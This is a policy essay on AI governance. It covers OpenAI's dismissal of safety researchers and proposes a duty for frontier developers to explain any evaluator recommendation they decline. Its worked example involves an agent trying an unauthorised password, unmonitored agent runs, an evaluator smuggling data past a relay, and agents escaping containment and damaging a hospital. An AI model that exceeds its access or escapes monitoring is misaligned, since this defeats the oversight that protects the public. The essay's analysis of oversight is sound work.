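Vague commitments are easier to keep than specific ones. Anthropic's safety policy promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review of its risk reports (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). When the August 2026 report came out, the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic had the power to request such a review but had not used it (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). By October, SecureBio was reviewing the report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic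 could fairly call that working towards the goal, but it could have said much the same without any review under way. Altman's promise of employee-like access was specific enough for outsiders to see within ten weeks that OpenAI had not yet met it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

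OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust". The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

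Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may legitimately fire people who leak its trade secrets, and may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But using disappearing messages does not prove that someone leaked, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. An evaluator needs the developer's staff to explain where to look and to correct its misunderstandings. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, their safest choice is to avoid them all. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

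The three researchers then recommended that OpenAI honour its promise of embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The leader accepted all of them without naming a measure or a date. OpenAI appointed assessors the following month, but all three researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

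### Whether cooperation depends on secrecy

Developers argue that they can be open with evaluators only if the exchange stays confidential. Anthropic's 2025 review supports this argument. The company gave METR an unredacted report, an internal critique and written answers to sensitive questions, including the one that exposed its mistake about training. It might have shared much less if METR could have published everything. METR agreed that the redacted details could plausibly help competitors. It also thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to have the right to check the review for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes to the review.

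But confidentiality can also hide how a company responded. METR's account of the open-weight model originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company handled the advice on risk criteria. OpenAI treated drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence for them. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, and a communications team could object to a sentence for reasons unrelated to trade secrets.

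OpenAI fixed weaknesses it had learned about privately, and Anthropic corrected its report before the public saw it, so the claim that companies easily ignore private advice is too strong. But a company can ignore private advice without being embarrassed publicly.

OpenAI publicly explained why it refused three urgent recommendations on the open-weight model, with no apparent harm to its business. It could probably have added a sentence on each of the other eight.

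## Drafting a duty for frontier developers

A statute could require a developer to give reasons for every recommendation it declines. Drafters could borrow most of the procedure from DORA and the FRONTIER Act, but they would still have to decide who may issue a recommendation, what counts as an explanation, and what happens if the developer and the regulator continue to disagree.

### Issuing the recommendation

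The simplest rule is that evaluators propose measures and only the regulator can issue a recommendation that the developer must answer. If every evaluator could trigger the duty, a developer that let in many of them would spend much of its time writing replies, and a careless evaluator could create that work without facing any consequences. But a busy or timid regulator might never pass on good advice, so the statute could require it to tell an evaluator within two weeks whether it will issue the recommendation and, if not, why.

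A regulator should need less evidence to make a recommendation than to issue an order, or it would gain little from being able to recommend. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a particular weakness would probably be enough where the developer is free to refuse, and the standard should rise as refusing becomes harder. Whatever the standard, the regulator should attach its evidence, because a developer cannot respond usefully to a concern it doesn't know about. If the evidence is classified, the regulator could show it to a few of the developer's staff who have security clearance.

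A developer that can comment on a draft can point out simple mistakes, such as a recommendation about a system it has already switched off. It can also use the opportunity to lobby. Five days is enough to correct facts, and the regulator can keep a record of its changes to the draft so that a later reviewer can see whether the developer persuaded the regulator to weaken the measure.

A recommendation can be too vague or too specific. A developer could claim to have followed "monitor internal agents better" without doing much, while a recommendation to install a particular monitoring program might be out of date within months. Stating the aim alongside the measure, for example that staff should learn of any unauthorised access within an hour, helps because the developer then knows what an alternative has to achieve.

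### What counts as an explanation

A statute that asks only for "reasons" will get boilerplate, as British company law did. It could require:

- reasons that respond to the regulator's evidence;
- an alternative measure with a completion date, or an argument for doing nothing;
- evidence for the alternative that an outsider can check;
- the risk that would remain;
- the signature of a named senior officer.

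ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Requiring an officer to sign each refusal would go further. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. An officer in that position has a strong reason to ask the engineers what is happening before signing. The officer will also ask the lawyers to remove anything risky, so the duty needs to be specific about what a refusal must contain.

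The test for whether an explanation is sufficient can be weak or strict. Under a completeness test, the regulator checks only that the explanation includes every required item, so a developer with good lawyers can pass. Under a reasonableness test, the regulator judges whether a competent developer could have reached the same decision on the same evidence. Under an equivalence test, like the one in Britain's Online Safety Act, the alternative must protect people at least as well as the recommended measure.

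An equivalence standard works badly when the recommendation itself is a mistake, because no alternative is "equivalent" to a harmful measure, such as using production safeguards in every cyber test. The standard should therefore also accept an explanation that shows, with evidence, that the measure would do more harm than good.

The regulator is the obvious choice to apply the test because it already has the evidence, but it would be judging criticism of its own recommendation. A separate team within the regulator, or a small panel of outside experts for the hardest disputes, would be fairer, but would take up more of the time of the few people who understand the subject.

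### Three defaults

The most important choice is what the developer must do while it disagrees.

**The developer may refuse if it explains.** The developer can carry on as before until the regulator proves its case for forcing a change, so delay favours the developer. OpenAI proposed something close to this in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) reproduces and annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

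Khan argues that this arrangement is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one. She also objects to the automatic permission, under which the law would restrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

**The developer must comply unless the regulator accepts its explanation.** This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Delay now hurts the developer, because a good alternative to the recommendation can become worthless while it waits for the regulator to read it. The regulator therefore needs a deadline as much as the developer does, and the statute has to say what happens if the regulator misses it. The statute could allow one short extension, during which the developer may use its alternative.

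**The developer may not refuse a recommendation on certain severe risks.** It can still argue for a different measure, but it must comply in the meantime. This is effectively an order, so the regulator should first have to show that the risk falls within the severe category. According to Khan, Anthropic's proposal would also let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

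The usual objection to the two stricter defaults is that the regulator may be wrong. It will be, sometimes, and a simple calculation shows how much that should matter. Suppose the two sides still disagree after exchanging their evidence. Let

- q be the chance that the regulator is right;
- H be the harm if the developer refuses a measure that was needed;
- C be the cost if it has to follow a mistaken one.

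Letting the developer refuse costs qH on average, and making it comply costs (1 − q)C. Compliance is the better default if

**q > C/(C + H)**

If a mistaken measure would cost $60 million and a wrongful refusal $20 million, the regulator would have to be right more than 75% of the time to justify the stricter default. If a wrongful refusal would instead cost $1 billion, being right 6% of the time would be enough, so the regulator should prevail even if it is usually wrong.

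But C can include more than money, and it could also be enormous if the mistaken measure hides a model's dangerous abilities from the people testing it. Nobody can calculate q with any confidence. The inequality supports a strict default more strongly when the risk is severe and C is fairly low, as with disconnecting an agent, than when the remedy could itself be dangerous.

### One recommendation from start to finish

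Suppose a developer called Larch carries out 50,000 internal runs a week in which a model has internet access. Automated monitors cover 46,000 of them. An evaluator discovers the 4,000 unmonitored runs and finds that in one of them an agent tried to use a password nobody had given it.

On day 0 the regulator sends Larch this evidence and a draft recommendation that Larch use no model internally with internet access until monitoring covers every such run. Larch has until day 4 to comment. Larch asks whether it has to stop all 50,000 runs or may just cut internet access for the ones it cannot monitor. The regulator meant the latter and says so in the final version on day 7, so Larch doesn't needlessly interrupt 46,000 monitored runs a week.

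The reply is due on day 21, as it would be under the FRONTIER Act's 14-day limit. Larch sends it a week early, and the regulator has seven days to judge it. An inadequate reply might read:

> Larch takes internal security extremely seriously. We already monitor the great majority of our internal model use and have several other layers of protection. We believe a blanket restriction would be disproportionate, and we will keep our approach under review.

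Every sentence in the reply could be true, but it does not mention the password, the number of unmonitored runs or a date by which anything will be done. "Several further layers" could mean almost anything, and nobody has signed the reply.

In a better reply, Larch first reports that it disconnected 3,600 of the 4,000 runs on day 8. The other 400 are security tests that check Larch's own software against newly discovered weaknesses, and they have to download files from outside. The monitor crashes in this test system, and engineers need until day 56 to fix it. Larch proposes to send all traffic from these tests through a relay until then. The relay will permit downloads from five approved addresses and block everything else, and staff will read its logs every day.

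In a statement signed by its head of security, Larch reports that its own security team tried 300 times to get past the relay and failed each time. Larch does not claim that this proves the relay is secure. When 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300, a standard approximation at 95% confidence), and a model might try something the team did not think of. Larch names this as the remaining risk and invites the regulator to send an outsider.

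The regulator has good reason to accept the invitation, because the package server through which OpenAI's agents escaped was fairly similar to a relay. An evaluator attacks the relay and on day 17 finds a way to smuggle data out inside a download request. Larch fixes the flaw on day 19, and the evaluator confirms the fix the next day. Neither the original recommendation nor Larch's first proposal would have revealed this flaw.

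| Default | After the vague reply | After the detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Larch may refuse if it explains | The regulator names Larch on day 31 and obtains an order on day 91, after 48,000 unmonitored runs | Larch keeps the 400 weekly tests running through the relay |
| Larch must comply unless the regulator accepts | Larch has to disconnect the runs on day 21, after 8,000 unmonitored runs | The regulator accepts the relay on day 21, until day 56 |
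| Larch may not refuse | Larch has to disconnect the runs on day 8, after about 570 unmonitored runs | Larch has to disconnect everything on day 8, and about 2,700 security tests wait |

The counts start on day 7, when Larch receives the final recommendation. The day 91 estimate allows ten weeks after the regulator rejects the reply for it to prove its case for an order, which may be optimistic.

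With the detailed reply, the case ends on day 56 under all three defaults. By then the monitor works in the test system, and the regulator closes the case after an evaluator checks a sample of runs. A promise to finish by day 56 would not be enough to close it.

In this example, the middle default works best. It ends the vague refusal ten weeks earlier than the first default does, and it avoids the delay to security tests that the third would cause. But this advantage depends on the regulator being able to judge a technical reply in a week. If the regulator took two months, Larch would have to stop the tests anyway, unless the law allowed it to use the relay in the meantime.

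The third default would suit an agent that is already attacking somebody, or the release of open weights that would help people make a biological weapon. It needs a narrow definition, which is hard to write. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", and that Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The statute would probably work better with a short list of situations than with a general phrase.

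### Penalties and the courts

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regimes with weak enforcement, weak verification or too little institutional capacity had more gaps in compliance. The paper suggests that a government regime for AI developers use corrective action plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of non-compliance.

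Each of these fits a different failure. A daily fine suits a developer that does not reply. A corrective action plan with dates suits one that accepted a measure and then did nothing, a case that DORA's public naming does not cover. Suspension suits one whose explanation was rejected, as long as it covers only the disputed activity. A regulator is unlikely to take Larch's products off the market over 4,000 internal runs, but it could suspend the runs.

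American courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, so a developer that is free to refuse a recommendation probably cannot sue over it. If the developer must comply once the regulator rejects its explanation, it can challenge that rejection in court. The judge would normally ask whether the regulator had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation, not whether the judge would have chosen the same measure. But judges would decide for themselves what the statute means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. If Congress leaves "monitoring" or "internal use" undefined, a court may interpret the term narrowly years later.

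The statute also has to say whether the measure applies during the lawsuit. If suing suspended it automatically, every developer would sue. A judge could instead suspend the measure when the developer shows that it is likely to win and that complying in the meantime would cause serious damage.

For emergencies, ARI proposes that an order take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during an expedited hearing, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This procedure would also work well for the no-refusal category, because the developer must obey immediately but the government must still prove its case.

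### Compelled speech

A duty to explain forces a company to say something, and in the United States the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. How strictly a court examines the duty depends on what the company must say.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to mention costs that clients might have to pay. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Later courts have accepted some other purposes. Commercial speech that falls outside *Zauderer* usually gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest. Most other compelled speech gets strict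 scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a California law on social media. The law required companies to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the attorney general would publish their reports. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

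That is a warning for any law that requires a developer to publish its view of what is dangerous. More recent rulings show that plain facts are much safer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use or rely on. The company that sued, xAI, has appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

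On 9 November the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a case about climate disclosure, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California can, for now, require large companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The state probably cannot require them to publish emissions by suppliers and customers, or reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court found that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and "subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject".

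These rulings are preliminary. In the climate case, Judge Bennett disagreed with the majority and would have blocked the emissions reports too, because in his view information does not become commercial speech merely by being useful to investors (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*). The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change the result.

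The number of unmonitored runs at Larch looks like emissions from a company's own chimneys, because it is a fact about Larch's operations that someone can count. The remaining risk looks more like the climate risk report, since Larch has to predict what an agent might do and judge whether that is acceptable. Larch could also argue that explaining its internal runs does not help customers choose a product, because nobody buys those runs. The training-data ruling relied heavily on customers' product choices.

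The government would have good arguments for a duty to publish a full explanation. Whether a relay can stop an agent is a more technical question than how a company should respond to climate policy. Preventing attacks on hospitals or power stations is a stronger interest than informing investors, and a recommendation to one company about one weakness is far narrower than a general reporting law. The duty might therefore survive even strict scrutiny, but enacting it would be a considerable risk.

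### Telling the regulator and telling the public

Much of that risk goes away if the developer sends its full explanation only to the regulator. Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information to a state agency, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit classed those reports as commercial speech. The court did not decide which level of scrutiny applied, according to its summary in a Supreme Court filing by the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026).

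Confidentiality does not entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online services write reports on how their products might harm children. The state argued that the reports were confidential. The court replied that the First Amendment can apply even to speech that only the government will read, and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. The law also required companies to reduce children's exposure to harmful content, so they had to judge other people's speech, which a recommendation on monitoring would not require.

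A careful statute could divide the material in this way:

| Material | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation, and whether the developer adopted it | The public | When the regulator has judged the reply |
| Countable facts, such as the share of runs monitored | The public | At the same time, unless they would help an attacker |
| Reasons, evidence and remaining risk | The regulator | With the reply |
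| The regulator's summary of the dispute | The public | After the developer has checked it for errors |
| The developer's own public statement | The public | Whenever it likes, if it wants to make one |

The regulator's summary is the government's own speech, so nobody compels the developer to say it. A developer that thinks the summary is unfair has a strong incentive to publish its reasons voluntarily. The law should also put the duty to report facts and the duty to give reasons in separate clauses, and provide that one survives if a court strikes down the other. After the climate ruling, a lower court must decide whether the valid part of California's emissions law can stand without the invalid part.

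The climate case bears on the choice of default. The court thought California could try to lower emissions by regulating them directly, without forcing anyone to speak. By the same reasoning, an order to disconnect unmonitored agents may be safer under the First Amendment than a duty to write publicly about them, even though the order would intrude much more on the business.

### Explanations that reveal weaknesses

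Larch's detailed reply reveals which 400 runs lack a monitor and how the relay works, which could help an attacker. Khan therefore wants developers to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and wants someone other than the developer to settle disputes about redactions. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact on grounds of security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything.

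A developer should have to justify each redaction separately. In the training-data case, xAI claimed that its datasets were trade secrets, but its arguments were mostly general and did not persuade the judge. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. If a redaction protects an unrepaired weakness, it can expire once the weakness is repaired. A fixed time limit would stop a developer from delaying the repair to keep an embarrassing weakness secret, though the regulator would need the power to extend the limit where publication would endanger people.

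The regulator's files are also a risk, because a collection of every frontier developer's known weaknesses would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. To limit this risk, inspectors could read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, but this would make it harder for a second official to check their work.

### Explanations as evidence in court

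Suppose an agent escapes through Larch's relay on day 40 and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and its lawyers ask for the reply in which Larch's head of security admitted that this might happen. A sensible company lawyer will foresee this and advise Larch either to follow every recommendation or to avoid admitting any risk when it refuses one.

One solution is to keep explanations out of court. US law already bars plaintiffs from using reports by the NTSB, the accident investigator, as evidence in suits for damages. That rule covers the investigator's conclusions, though, and does not stop plaintiffs from proving the underlying facts. Complete protection for a developer's explanation would go further and could reward the wrong behaviour, since Larch could acknowledge a danger in its explanation, do nothing about it and prevent its victims from using the explanation to prove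 that it knew.

A narrower protection would restrict only the regulator. Under ARI's proposal on disclosures about automated research, the government could never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Developers could correct honest mistakes without penalty, but knowingly false statements would be punishable. Applied to safety recommendations, the same rule would let Larch admit the remaining risk without being fined for the admission, though the hospital could still use Larch's reply.

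This would hurt Larch less than its lawyers might fear, because the regulator's file also shows that Larch tested the relay, invited an outsider to attack it and repaired the flaw the outsider found. A court could well decide that this was reasonable care.

Legislators also have to decide how much protection from liability a developer gets for following a recommendation. A complete defence would encourage developers to adopt measures they know are wrong. It seems better to treat compliance as evidence of care, which a plaintiff can rebut by showing that the developer knew the measure would fail. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor ARI's offers a blanket exemption from liability, but Khan notes that OpenAI leaves open whether compliance would count as a defence or only as evidence.

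### Evaluators who soften their findings

Evaluators who know that a finding will be published may soften it to keep their access or avoid a dispute over wording. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, apart from what METR's investigators admitted about drafting their Hugging Face report.

Keeping everything confidential would remove some of this pressure, but the public would then depend entirely on the regulator. Evaluators could instead send the regulator their full findings before the developer sees a draft, and publish a shorter version later. If the public version is much milder, the regulator can ask why. The regulator should also sign the recommendation, so that the developer's dispute is with a public authority rather than a small nonprofit that relies on the developer for future access.

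ARI also proposes that developers pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, that the share of an evaluator's income from any one developer be capped, and that evaluators rotate. Two evaluators would sometimes examine the same company, and a marked difference between their reports would prompt a review. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, rotation may often replace someone who understands a developer's systems with someone who has to learn them from scratch.

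### Conflicting advice from several countries

A developer that sells worldwide could receive recommendations from authorities in Washington, Brussels, London and Canberra. Most would probably overlap, but some could conflict. For example, one authority might want Larch to keep full transcripts of its agents' work for two years so that investigators can study an incident, while another might want the transcripts deleted after 30 days because they contain personal data.

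If both authorities issued binding orders, Larch would have to break one of them. Under comply or explain, it can follow one recommendation and cite it as the reason for declining the other, which is one of the better arguments for allowing refusals. Developers could abuse this by choosing whichever advice is cheaper, so the law should accept a conflict as a reason only if the developer shows that it cannot satisfy both. Larch might be able to satisfy both, for example, by removing the personal data after 30 days and keeping the rest. It should also have to send its explanation to both authorities, who may find that their recommendations conflict less than Larch suggests.

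A single lead authority for each developer could settle such conflicts before they reach the company. Other authorities would send their proposed recommendations to the lead authority, which would combine them into one list and judge the developer's replies. In the United States, OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access.

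The closest precedent between countries is European data protection law, under which a company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU office. For several large American technology companies that is Ireland, whose regulator other countries have often criticized as too slow or too lenient. The law allows a board of European regulators to overrule the national one. In 2023 the board overruled Ireland's decision not to fine Meta over transfers of data to the United States, and Ireland then had to impose a fine of €1.2 billion.

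That remedy works because EU law binds all the regulators involved. No treaty binds AI regulators in the same way. If the developer's home country provided the lead authority, the United States would lead for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and other governments would have to trust its judgement about risks to their own citizens. The United States also has no federal law yet that would require those companies to reply to safety recommendations.

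A more modest agreement is easier to imagine. The home authority would collect the recommendations, point out conflicts and share the full replies with the other authorities within a fixed time. If it failed to act, any of the others could send its own recommendation directly. Each country would keep its emergency powers, because no government is likely to wait for a foreign regulator's permission while an agent is attacking its hospitals.
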